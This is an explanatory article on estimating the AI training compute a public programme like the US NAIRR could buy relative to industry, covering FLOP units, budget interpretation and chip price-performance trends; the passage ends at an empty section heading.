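# Estimating how much AI training compute a public programme could buy compared with industry

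## What the calculation asks and how it is set up

Public AI compute programmes are government schemes that pay for computing hardware and share it among researchers who cannot afford their own. Estimating what such a programme could buy means converting its budget into a number of arithmetic operations and comparing that with the number companies use to train their models. Legislators need this estimate when they set a budget, as does anyone asking whether a university could attempt a frontier training run, one of the largest in the world at the time. In the United States, a 2023 plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared computing and data programme for researchers, proposed 2.25 billion dollars for resources over six years.

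Such plans respond to a shift in who trains large models. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from companies, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and one from academia alone. (The count uses a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand, so it covers prominent models and not all research.) Academic hardware is modest by comparison. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The survey recruited by word of mouth and social media, so the percentages are rough. The United States began its public response with a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, which supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two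 and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation added 35 million dollars for a centre to run a permanent version. Some evidence complicates the split between universities and companies. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that computing resources were correlated with national funding and with citations, but not strongly with whether the researchers worked in academia or industry. However, published papers leave out the experiments that nobody tried because they lacked chips, and only 17 per cent of respondents to *$100K or 100 Days* reported training even a small model (under a billion parameters) from scratch.

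### Units

Training a model is a very long series of additions and multiplications. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Many sources write "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse.

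Take Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Training runs fall short of the peak, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 does this much in a day:

9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 86,400 s ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

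Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This figure is derived from training times that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calculated in its 2024 assessment of the NAIRR pilot. A single H100 GPU would need about 1,700 years to do the same training.

Forty per cent is a fairly generous working value. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training on the H800, a chip related to the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. Untuned software does much worse. When Khandelwal and colleagues timed ordinary academic set-ups, a calculation that assumed full speed was too optimistic by a factor of six.

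The H100 is an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic. Accelerators include graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator has several peak speeds because speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, both marked with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a reference page for users of a university cluster, explains that the starred speeds apply "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros that follow a set pattern, and that the ordinary or "dense" speeds are half as high. Halving the 16-bit speed gives the figure of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Comparing the largest listed speed with a dense 16-bit speed from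 elsewhere would therefore introduce a factor-of-four error.

Since large computing sites mix many kinds of chip, analysts often convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit speeds would usually give about the same ratio, because halving the bits tends to double the speed of every chip. Stanford HAI puts the world's capacity at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre at 1.5 million in November 2026.

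The unit is imprecise. It compares rated speeds, and real performance can differ because of memory or networking. The count also depends on which version of the H100 is used. CSET equated the pilot's 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with roughly 5,000 H100s, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. That matches the slower plug-in card (the PCIe version), but the calculation above uses the faster SXM version. With the SXM version, the same machines come to about 3,800 H100s, a quarter fewer.

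The last basic quantity is price-performance, the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI prices an H100 at 26,000 dollars in 2025, which gives about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. Newer chips provide more speed per dollar. The average across all the accelerators in Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025 was about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations per second are the speed multiplied by the number of bits, so dividing by 16 gives the 16-bit speed, about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. These prices cover the chip or its module, but not the rest of the server or the building.

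### The model as a product

Governments rarely spend a multi-year budget in one go, so the model treats it as a series of instalments, each of which buys hardware at the prices of its own date. The compute from one instalment is a product of six factors, and the programme's compute is the sum over instalments:

C = Σ (B × a × p × u × T × r)

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| C | training compute | FLOP |
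| B | budget instalment | dollars |
| a | share of the instalment spent on accelerators | none |
| p | price-performance at the purchase date | FLOP/s per dollar |
| u | utilisation | none |
| T | time for which the chips are in use | seconds |
| r | share of that time given to the training run | none |

The dollars and seconds cancel, leaving a number of FLOP. For example, suppose a programme has 100 million dollars and spends half of it on accelerators at the average price-performance of late 2025. It runs them for a year at 40 per cent utilisation and uses a quarter of that year to train one model. The accelerators have a combined peak speed of 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that utilisation, they deliver about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so a quarter of a year yields 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-4.

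Most mistakes with this kind of formula come from factors that overlap or leave a gap between them. If p is the price of a bare chip, a must exclude spending on servers and the network as well as on staff, power and buildings. If p is the price of a complete server, a can be larger. Setting a to 1 makes the exclusive-spending assumption that the whole budget buys computing hardware. Utilisation, u, describes how much of the chips' capacity the run uses while it is on them, and the share of time, r, accounts for the hours that go to other users. Idle time between jobs should lower r or T, and lowering u as well would count the loss twice.

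Denain and Wu use the core of this equation in reverse. They start from the FLOP of a known model, divide by peak speed, utilisation and 3,600 to get chip-hours, and multiply by a rental price of 1.50 to 3.00 dollars an hour to get the cost. The same method can check the invented case. At two dollars an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with the H100's speed would cost about 20 million dollars to rent. That looks reasonable beside a 100 million dollar purchase that has been used for only a quarter of its first year.

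The comparison with industry needs the same product a second time, with industry's values. Dividing one by the other gives

C(public) / C(industry) = [B(public) / B(industry)] × [a(public) / a(industry)] × [p(public) / p(industry)] × [u(public) / u(industry)] × [T(public) / T(industry)] × [r(public) / r(industry)]

The formula is exact if each side makes one purchase. With several purchases, it is exact only if each factor is an average weighted by the product of the factors to its left. For example, the average price-performance must be weighted by the accelerator dollars in each instalment. Plain averages give the wrong total because the factors are correlated. A later instalment buys better chips but leaves fewer years to use them, so multiplying the plain averages of p and T would overstate the total.

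The ratio is usually easier to estimate than either amount of compute, because factors common to both sides cancel. If the government and the company buy the same chip on the same day, its speed and price cancel. An error about precision also cancels if it affects both sides equally. Differences in timing do not cancel. A government that buys two years after a company gets about 2.2 times as much speed per dollar if Epoch AI's recent trend of 49 per cent a year continues. Judging whether the public share, however small, is enough to train a useful model requires an estimate of the absolute amount of compute, not just the ratio.

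### Three questions for one equation

The amount of training the programme could do over its whole life is a sum over every instalment, where T is the time from installation until the chips retire or the programme ends, and r is the share of that time spent on training of any kind.

The calculation for the largest single model the programme could train at a given date counts only the chips installed by then, and T becomes the length of one training run. CSET used estimates of 95 days for GPT-4 and 100 days for Google's Gemini Ultra. A chip in service for five years does about 18 times as much work as it can contribute to one 100-day run, so a programme with a large lifetime total of compute can still fall well short of the frontier at any given date.

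How big is the programme relative to industry? This is the ratio form, and its answer depends on which industry quantity goes underneath.

CSET's assessment of the NAIRR pilot contains an answer to each. It covers six computing sites as they stood in April 2024, with every speed converted to 16-bit precision. On single runs, all the machines together at full speed would have needed 64 days to train GPT-4. No project could have had them all, but one supercomputer, Summit, held 87.5 per cent of the capacity and could have trained GPT-4 alone in 73 days. Summit was due to close that October, which would leave the pilot with an eighth of its capacity before any additions. On total compute, the hours that the pilot had granted to AI projects came to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but too little for GPT-4. On the comparison with industry, the pilot had the equivalent of 5,000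 H100s, one-seventieth of the 350,000 that Meta said it intended to buy by the end of 2024.

CSET estimated that the pilot could train GPT-4 in 64 days, yet its estimate of the pilot's total compute is too small to train GPT-4 at all. The two estimates treat r differently. The training time assumes that the machines do nothing else, whereas the total counts only the hours granted to AI projects, which amount to less than ten days of the pilot's full capacity. (The true total was somewhat higher, because CSET left out some hours that were not tied to a particular system.) CSET acknowledged that it also assumed full utilisation throughout. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 64 days become 160 and the total falls to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

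The comparison can change just as much depending on which industry compute is counted. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Any public programme therefore looks ten times as large when compared with the final runs as when compared with the total. That ratio is based on spending, and the final runs' share of the actual FLOP was probably above a tenth because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. The compute a developer uses can also differ from the compute it owns, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the two for leading developers.

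Even a well-chosen comparator needs a date, because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continues, a public machine that could match the world's largest training run when it opens could supply about a fifth of the compute used in the largest run a year later.

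## Fixing the public budget

B is the amount a programme can spend on hardware at a known date. Governments usually announce a single total that covers several years and combines hardware with staff and services, often before a legislature has voted for any of it. To estimate B from this total, an analyst has to work out which budget lines pay for computing, when an agency would spend them and whether anyone has provided the money yet.

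### The budget lines of the NAIRR plan

The 2023 plan for the NAIRR is a useful case because it includes the reasoning behind its numbers. Congress asked for it in a law passed in 2020, and a task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations delivered it in January 2023. The budget in the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) has three lines, here in millions of 2022 dollars:

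| Line | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | 375 | 375 | 2,250 |
| Operating body | 70 | 60 | 370 |
| External evaluation | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 450 | 440 | 2,650 |

The Task Force rounded the total to 2.6 billion dollars. Its summary estimates that the operating body would cost 55 to 65 million a year, slightly less than the 70 million in the detailed budget for the first year, when start-up costs are highest. That body would build a web portal, train users, integrate data and support advisory boards. Other organisations, the resource providers, would own and run the computers, so only the 2.25 billion budgeted for them could be spent on accelerators.

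Even the 2.25 billion covers much more than chips, and the budget has no separate line for computing. The plan's "resources" include supercomputers, ordinary servers, cloud contracts, datasets, secure systems for sensitive data, software, courses and testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems). Every provider would also have to employ staff to help its users, and a provider of courses might buy almost no equipment.

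Drawing on other federally funded computing centres, the NAIRR Task Force held in its plan that a year's operation of a machine should cost no more than 20 per cent of the purchase price. At that limit, six years of operation cost 1.2 times the purchase price, so the purchase takes 1/2.2 of the award, or about 45 per cent. For the whole 2.25 billion dollars, that is about 1.01 billion for hardware. This is probably an overestimate. Machines that cost less than the limit to run would leave more for hardware, but awards for data and training would leave much less, and the hardware itself includes storage and networks as well as accelerators.

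The dates take more interpretation than the amounts. The yearly budget suggests steady spending of 375 million dollars, but the Task Force wanted agencies to bring in new providers every two years, with 750 million dollars for each round and a six-year life for each provider. It expected the programme to start serving users about two years after launch. If every round takes that long to open, the budget becomes the following stream, in millions of 2022 dollars:

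| Round | Award | Years in service | Buying hardware | Running it for six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of year 1 | 3 to 8 | 337.5 | 412.5 |
| 2 | start of year 3 | 5 to 10 | 337.5 | 412.5 |
| 3 | start of year 5 | 7 to 12 | 337.5 | 412.5 |
| Total | | | 1,012.5 | 1,237.5 |

The delay is an assumption, and it is probably too long for rounds 2 and 3, because the plan allows extra time only for the first. One passage in the plan schedules full capacity for "near the end of year 2", which is impossible with three rounds two years apart. In another passage, agencies are expected to have funded the full set of resources three years after the service opens, which fits the schedule above. The price-performance, p, depends on when a provider orders its hardware, which is between the award and the opening.

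On this schedule, the last machines would start work just as the funding period ended, so the six years of funding would not be six years of full service. An estimate of lifetime training compute can include the work those machines do in years 7 to 12, because their awards cover running costs. That work falls outside an estimate of what researchers could do within the six years.

The budget for a single training run is much smaller than the budget for the programme. The NAIRR Task Force capped each award at 200 million dollars and wanted at least six awards in every round. About 90 million dollars of a 200 million dollar award would go to hardware, which is less than a tenth of the programme's total hardware money. Large training runs normally need chips on one fast network, so that 90 million would limit the size of the largest model the programme could train. Dividing 2.25 billion dollars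 by the price of a chip, and treating all those chips as one cluster, would overestimate the compute available for a single run by more than a factor of ten, even before other corrections.

### How the Task Force arrived at the sum

The NAIRR Task Force based its budget on the number of researchers, not on the cost of training a frontier model. It started from what one federal agency had invested in advanced computing between the 2016 and 2021 financial years. Demand had exceeded supply (the plan gives "oversubscription of about 125 percent"), so the Task Force estimated what the agency would have needed to spend to meet it. This came to a little over 1 billion dollars for about 19,000 users, or 53 million dollars per thousand users. The Task Force then added money for data, software and training, and assumed that both the number of AI researchers and the scale of investment would keep growing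 rapidly. These additions roughly doubled the figure. The budget section does not itemise them, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase was for computing.

The plan's capacity target allows a cross-check on the budget. At full size, the programme was to supply 140 to 180 million hours on nodes (servers) with four GPUs each, enough to give 150,000 researchers 1,000 hours apiece. If those are hours per year, they require about 16,000 to 20,500 nodes, or 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs, running continuously. A budget of 1.01 billion dollars would allow 12,000 to 16,000 dollars per GPU, including a share of the server and network. Epoch AI's price for an H100 in 2025 was 26,000 dollars for the chip alone. The user count also points to a shortfall, since at 53 million dollars per thousand users, 2.25 billion dollars would serve about 42,000 of the 150,000 researchers.

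So the budget covers the target only if the chips are much cheaper than H100s or prices fall considerably. Prices will probably fall, and the NAIRR Task Force stated that it had not allowed for this or for inflation. But an analyst who uses the plan's GPU-hours without checking them against the budget may overestimate the size of the programme.

The target also shows how the planners expected people to use the machines. They would serve either 150,000 ordinary users, or 75,000 users and up to 120 teams a year working on problems at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The planners hoped that at least one of the first machines could train a model with a trillion parameters. Such work is large for a university, but thousands of small projects would still use most of the machines' time, and r, the share of time given to any one training run, would be small.

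### From proposed money to spent money

A public programme in the United States can have a very different budget at each stage of funding. A proposal is a request, and an authorisation is a law that sets up a programme and may cap its funding. Neither provides money to buy chips. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit money, usually for one financial year at a time. The agency then makes awards and pays the bills as work proceeds.

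The 2.25 billion dollars was a proposal. The NAIRR Task Force attached a draft law that would have authorised 440 million dollars a year for the 2023 to 2028 financial years, 2.64 billion in all. Even if Congress had passed it unchanged, it would still have had to appropriate the money each year. The plan also called for Congress to divide the money for resource providers among several agencies, any of which could have received less than its share.

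The National Science Foundation (NSF) began without that law. Its January 2024 pilot brought in 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run a permanent operations centre. The private partners gave computing time, data, models and software, and NSF drew on supercomputers and support services that it was already funding. The pilot rested on an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman confirmed that the pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The 2023 budget did not pay for the pilot's computing capacity, so no one can derive that capacity from it.

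Congress is still considering whether to give the programme a basis in law. The House version of the CREATE AI Act dates from March 2025, and the House Science Committee approved an amended text by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. In early September, LegiScan's page tracking the bill, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), listed no later step. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has suggested that a package of AI bills from the same committee could reach the House floor as one bill in December. It is unclear whether the package would include the CREATE AI Act.

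Passing the bill might not add any money. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), introduced on 29 April, contains no sum and authorises no appropriation, so enacting it would not by itself change B. It omits the 440 million dollars a year in the 2023 draft. It would require NSF to establish the NAIRR and set up an office to draw up a budget and coordinate contributions. The office could also charge some users fees.

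Meanwhile, NSF has funded the programme's administration. In September 2026 it added 35 million dollars to pay the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award corresponds to the plan's budget line for the operating body, which is separate from the 2.25 billion. It is about a ninth of the 310 million dollars that the NAIRR Task Force wanted for that body over the first five years.

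The centre also cannot buy the chips. In its call for bids, NSF ruled out using the award to acquire or operate the hardware on which researchers do their projects, and allowed only "ancillary supporting hardware or services". The centre may not run competitions to fund computing providers either. It therefore contributes nothing to B.

Federal spending on computers for the NAIRR is not necessarily zero, however. When NSF announced the award, it said the new centre would coordinate with separate NSF programmes, including one for regional AI computing hubs. The Texas centre also leads a large NSF computing facility with its own budget. Other budget lines pay for these machines, which also serve users outside the NAIRR. Estimating the programme as it exists in 2026 would mean going through those lines and counting only the share of each machine that NAIRR users receive. An estimate based on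 2.25 billion dollars should be labelled "proposed", because the government has not funded that programme. It is still useful, for instance for judging whether the proposal was large enough.

### British and European programmes

The UK government's AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 needs much less interpretation than the NAIRR plan, for which the nearest available figure was a rule of thumb for all hardware. The UK plan includes 750 million pounds for a machine due in 2030, of which 400 million is for chips. The chip share is therefore about 53 per cent, and the analyst can use 400 million pounds directly as B × a. The purchase date should be set close to 2030, regardless of when the plan was announced, and p should be the price-performance expected then.

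The government has separately committed another 750 million pounds to a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh. Because the two sums are equal and both pay for public computing, a reader of press coverage could easily treat them as one programme, or apply the 400 million pound chip figure to the wrong machine. They need separate rows in any estimate, with separate dates.

The European Union's AI gigafactories are larger, and their budget is harder to establish. The European Commission announced a 20 billion euro fund for them when it launched its InvestAI initiative in February 2025. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 foresaw up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Five sites would average 4 billion euros each, or 40,000 euros per chip, including the chip's share of the site's other costs. That is a plausible order of magnitude, but it is based on targets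 for funding and chips rather than on purchases. The Commission had not chosen the sites when it published the action plan, so an estimate based on these documents requires assumed purchase dates.

The 20 billion euros also includes private money. The Commission designed the fund so that the EU budget would absorb some of the risk for other investors, and said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. All the investment counts when estimating how much computing the sites will contain, but an estimate of how much public researchers will get should use the share of machine time that the public partners secure in return for their money, which may be well below the total.

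### A checklist for an announced sum

The same points come up with almost any programme, and most of them can change B by more than a rounding error.

- Years covered: list the years in which the agency can commit money and, separately, the years in which the machines will run. Check whether later years depend on a review. NSF, for example, plans to assess the operations centre after 24 months and makes continued funding depend on performance and on the money being available.

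- Currency and inflation: find out whether the sum is in constant or current prices. The NAIRR plan uses 2022 dollars, but its draft law would have fixed the same number of dollars every year. With 3 per cent inflation, 375 million dollars a year from 2023 to 2028 is worth about 2.03 billion in 2022 dollars, a tenth less than planned. The correction must match the hardware prices: if the price trend is in current dollars, the budget should be too, or the estimate will count inflation twice. Programmes outside the United States face exchange rates as well, because the main AI chip suppliers price in dollars. At 1.30 dollars to the pound, Britain's 400 million pounds is 520 million dollars, and at 1.20 it is 480 million.

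- New or relabelled money: ask what the government would have spent anyway. The NAIRR Task Force wanted its first funding round to bring in existing machines that needed no extra funds. Such machines add to what users of the programme can reach, but they add nothing to the country's total capacity, and counting them both under the NAIRR and under their original programme would double them.

- Private co-funding: record who pays and what they get back. In the NAIRR plan, a company or university could contribute equipment in exchange for computing time or other benefits. If a partner pays for a fifth of a machine and keeps a fifth of its hours, public users gain nothing from the partner's money beyond any savings from building a larger machine.

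- Donated computing time: enter it as chip-hours, because no purchase takes place and neither a nor p applies. Donors often state gifts as cloud credits in dollars, and the conversion depends on the hourly price they charge against the credit. A credit of 1 million dollars is 500,000 chip-hours at two dollars an hour, but fewer than 170,000 at six. Not every gift is computing, either. The pilot's partners also gave datasets, models and software licences, which may be valuable to researchers but contribute no FLOP.

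## Projecting how much computing power a dollar will buy

A budget for 2028 or 2030 will buy chips that have no price yet, so the price-performance in the model, p, has to be a forecast. Most analysts collect the speeds and prices of past chips, fit a growth rate to them and assume the growth will continue. Published growth rates differ widely, but much of the difference comes from numerical precision.

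### Fitting a trend

The analyst divides each chip's peak speed by its price to get FLOP/s per dollar, and notes the chip's release date. If price-performance grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln p(t) = a + b × t

Here t is the time in years. Linear regression finds the values of a and b that make the squared distances between the line and the data as small as possible. The slope, b, gives both of the usual measures of growth:

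annual growth: g = e^b − 1

doubling time: D = ln 2 / b = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For example, growth of 49 per cent a year means b = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.399, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years. In the other direction, g = 2^(1/D) − 1, so a doubling time of 2.1 years means growth of 39 per cent a year. To extend the trend, the analyst takes a known price-performance p₀ at date t₀ and multiplies it:

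p(t) = p₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

Regression also gives a standard error for the slope, b, which measures how much the slope would vary between samples. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this error by e^b to get the error of the growth rate, and by ln 2 / b² to get that of the doubling time. Dividing by b² makes the doubling times of slow trends especially uncertain. With a standard error of 0.06, a slope of 0.4 gives a doubling time of 1.7 years with an error of about 0.3, while a slope of 0.2 gives 3.5 years with an error of about 1. Other analysts use bootstrap resampling, in which a computer redraws the data at random many times, fits a line to each new sample and reports the range that contains, say, 90 per cent of the results.

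These intervals cover only the uncertainty in estimating the past growth rate from the data. They don't include the chance that growth will speed up or slow down, which matters more in a six-year projection.

### Estimates since 2022

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), writing for Epoch AI, studied the price-performance of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, using their speeds in 32-bit arithmetic. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all 470 GPUs, and every 2.07 years (95 per cent interval 1.54 to 3.13 years) across the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used.

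Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred a figure of about 2.5 years, although analysts of AI compute often pick their 2.07-year figure because it describes AI hardware. The chips AI researchers used in the early years were middling value for money, while the later ones were among the best available. If laboratories were simply choosing better chips as their budgets grew, a trend line fitted to those chips would rise faster than the technology improved. The two estimates also did not differ significantly.

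Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn and others, found that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for 33 AI chips at 32-bit precision, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. It adjusted release prices for inflation. For chips that companies only rented out, it estimated a price from Google's cloud prices by assuming a 40 per cent profit margin.

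The 2023 study measures FLOP per dollar, whereas the model's p is in FLOP/s per dollar. It assumes that each chip works for two years, or 63 million seconds, so its best chip, a consumer graphics card, provides 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Dividing by 63 million seconds gives about 6.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The fixed lifetime does not affect the growth rate, but using the FLOP-per-dollar figure as p would count the chip's working life twice, because the model multiplies p by T.

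Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. For 16-bit arithmetic, speed grew by 62 per cent a year and release prices by 15 per cent, so speed per dollar grew by 41 per cent. For 32-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew by 31 per cent a year. At the 16-bit rates, six years of growth would multiply speed by 18 and speed per dollar by 8, so using the trend in speed to project speed per dollar would more than double the projection.

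All these studies give a rarely sold chip as much weight as a popular one, but Epoch AI's 2026 series weights chips by sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by total spending on them in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips. A log-linear fit to the 12 quarters shows performance per dollar growing by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate, it doubles about every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard of AI trends still gives the same rate.

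The growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6 per cent a year, because buyers mostly chose Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. The average then roughly doubled within a year as they moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which accounted for 79 per cent of spending by the end of 2025. In the last quarter of the series, when that move was largely complete, the average rose by only 2 or 3 per cent.

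A straight line fitted to data like these can be well off at any given date. In the third quarter of 2024, the line was about 25 per cent above actual price-performance, and a year later it was about 15 per cent below. Trends fitted to shorter periods make much worse forecasts. Over six years, growth of 6 per cent a year would multiply price-performance by 1.4, while annual doubling would multiply it by 64.

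The table shows what each estimate would mean for a purchase six years away. The last row gives the doubling time for 16-bit arithmetic used in a published estimate of the NAIRR's computing power.

| Estimate | Precision | Doubling time (years) | Annual growth | Factor over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022, all GPUs | 32-bit | 2.46 | 33% | 5.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2022, GPUs used in AI research | 32-bit | 2.07 | 40% | 7.5 |
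| Epoch AI, 2023 | 32-bit | 2.1 | 39% | 7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 16-bit | 2.0 | 41% | 8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | each chip's best | 1.7 | 49% | 12 |
| Estimate for the NAIRR | 16-bit | 0.8 | 138% | 180 |

(Compounding 49 per cent directly gives 11 rather than 12, because 1.7 years is a rounded figure.)

Inflation makes a smaller difference. In current dollars, Epoch AI's rate is 45 per cent a year, which gives a factor of 9 over six years. The NAIRR plan is in 2022 dollars, so the inflation-adjusted rate is the right one to use.

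### Why the 0.8-year figure is misleading

The 0.8-year doubling time comes from the chip prices and 16-bit speeds in the data behind Epoch AI's 2023 study. During the years those data cover, chipmakers changed how their chips do 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no hardware for it before 2016. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and about 15 times as fast on the H100.

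Moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores raises a customer's price-performance only once. If the jump happens partway through the data, a regression can't separate it from steady progress. Suppose underlying price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and the data cover four years. Steady progress multiplies price-performance by 3.7 in that time. If the move to tensor cores adds a factor of 8, the total is 30, or 4.9 doublings. The apparent doubling time is then 0.8 years instead of 2.1.

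Extending this rate for six years assumes that similar jumps will continue. The factor of 180 is 25 times the factor from a 2.1-year doubling time. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so even going from 16 bits to one would give a factor of only 16. In any case, a projection for 16-bit arithmetic can't include gains from using fewer bits.

Earlier studies show how much the format matters. Bergal (2019) found doubling times of 4.4 years at 32 bits, 3.0 years at 16 bits and 1.8 years for a newer 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that the last estimate used only nine data points. From data on 91 GPUs, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found a doubling time of about 2.3 years at 16 bits, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years, well above 0.8.

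Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 41 per cent a year includes the same jump. They used the 32-bit speed for chips without 16-bit hardware, and they estimate that 16-bit support and tensor cores together raised speed roughly tenfold. Their data span 18 years, so the jump distorts the growth rate much less than it would in a short series, but a tenfold increase over 18 years is still equivalent to growth of about 14 per cent a year.

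It would still be a mistake to remove every one-off gain from a trend, because chipmakers have kept finding new ones, such as faster memory and packages that join two chips into one. Some of these will have successors, but gains from cutting the number of bits must eventually end because there are only so many bits to cut.

### Testing the 49 per cent figure

Epoch AI's 2026 series has a milder version of this problem. It counts bit-operations per second in each chip's best format. This is fair as long as halving the bits doubles the speed, but it fails when a manufacturer speeds up one format much more than the others.

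Nvidia did this with Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Blackwell. The company sells both versions in racks of 72 GPUs, called the GB200 and the GB300. The specifications that NVIDIA publishes for the GB200 and NVIDIA publishes for the GB300, converted to dense speeds for a single GPU, are as follows, in thousands of trillions of operations per second:

| Format | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
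| 16-bit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit | 5 | 5 |
| 4-bit | 10 | 15 |

The GB300 improves on the GB200's arithmetic speed only at 4 bits. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reference page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also describes the upgrade as one of 4-bit speed and memory. If each chip is rated at its fastest number format, the GB300 performs 50 per cent better than the GB200, but a training run at 8 or 16 bits would gain no arithmetic speed.

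The GB300 is also more expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its sales data, lists a price of 38,000 to 49,000 dollars per GPU, compared with 33,000 to 42,000 for the GB200. In the 2026 series, a dollar spent on GB300s buys 2.33 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s in 2025. At 8 or 16 bits, the ratio falls to 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76.

The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, so this correction changes the trend. Recalculating the quarterly averages with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed and refitting the line reduces growth from 49 to about 40 per cent a year. The doubling time becomes about two years, and the six-year growth factor falls from 11 to 7.6.

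The starting level for late 2025 changes too, from 8.8 × 10¹⁰ to about 7.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits.

The correction may be too strict, because developers are beginning to train models with 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs using the company's 4-bit format completed a standard benchmark, part of the training of a 405-billion-parameter language model, in 64.6 minutes, 1.9 times as fast as an earlier entry that used 8 bits. NVIDIA is describing its own product, and other hardware or software changes between the two entries may explain part of the gain. Even so, the gain was well short of the threefold difference between the chip's rated 4-bit and 8-bit speeds.

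If 4-bit training becomes normal, both public programmes and companies will benefit. The gain would happen only once, so it belongs in the level of p, not in the growth rate. 4-bit training would also make "training compute" harder to compare over time, since a FLOP count doesn't show how many bits each operation used. For a programme that expects to train at 8 or 16 bits, 40 per cent is a better reading of Epoch AI's data than 49 per cent.

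### What different buyers pay

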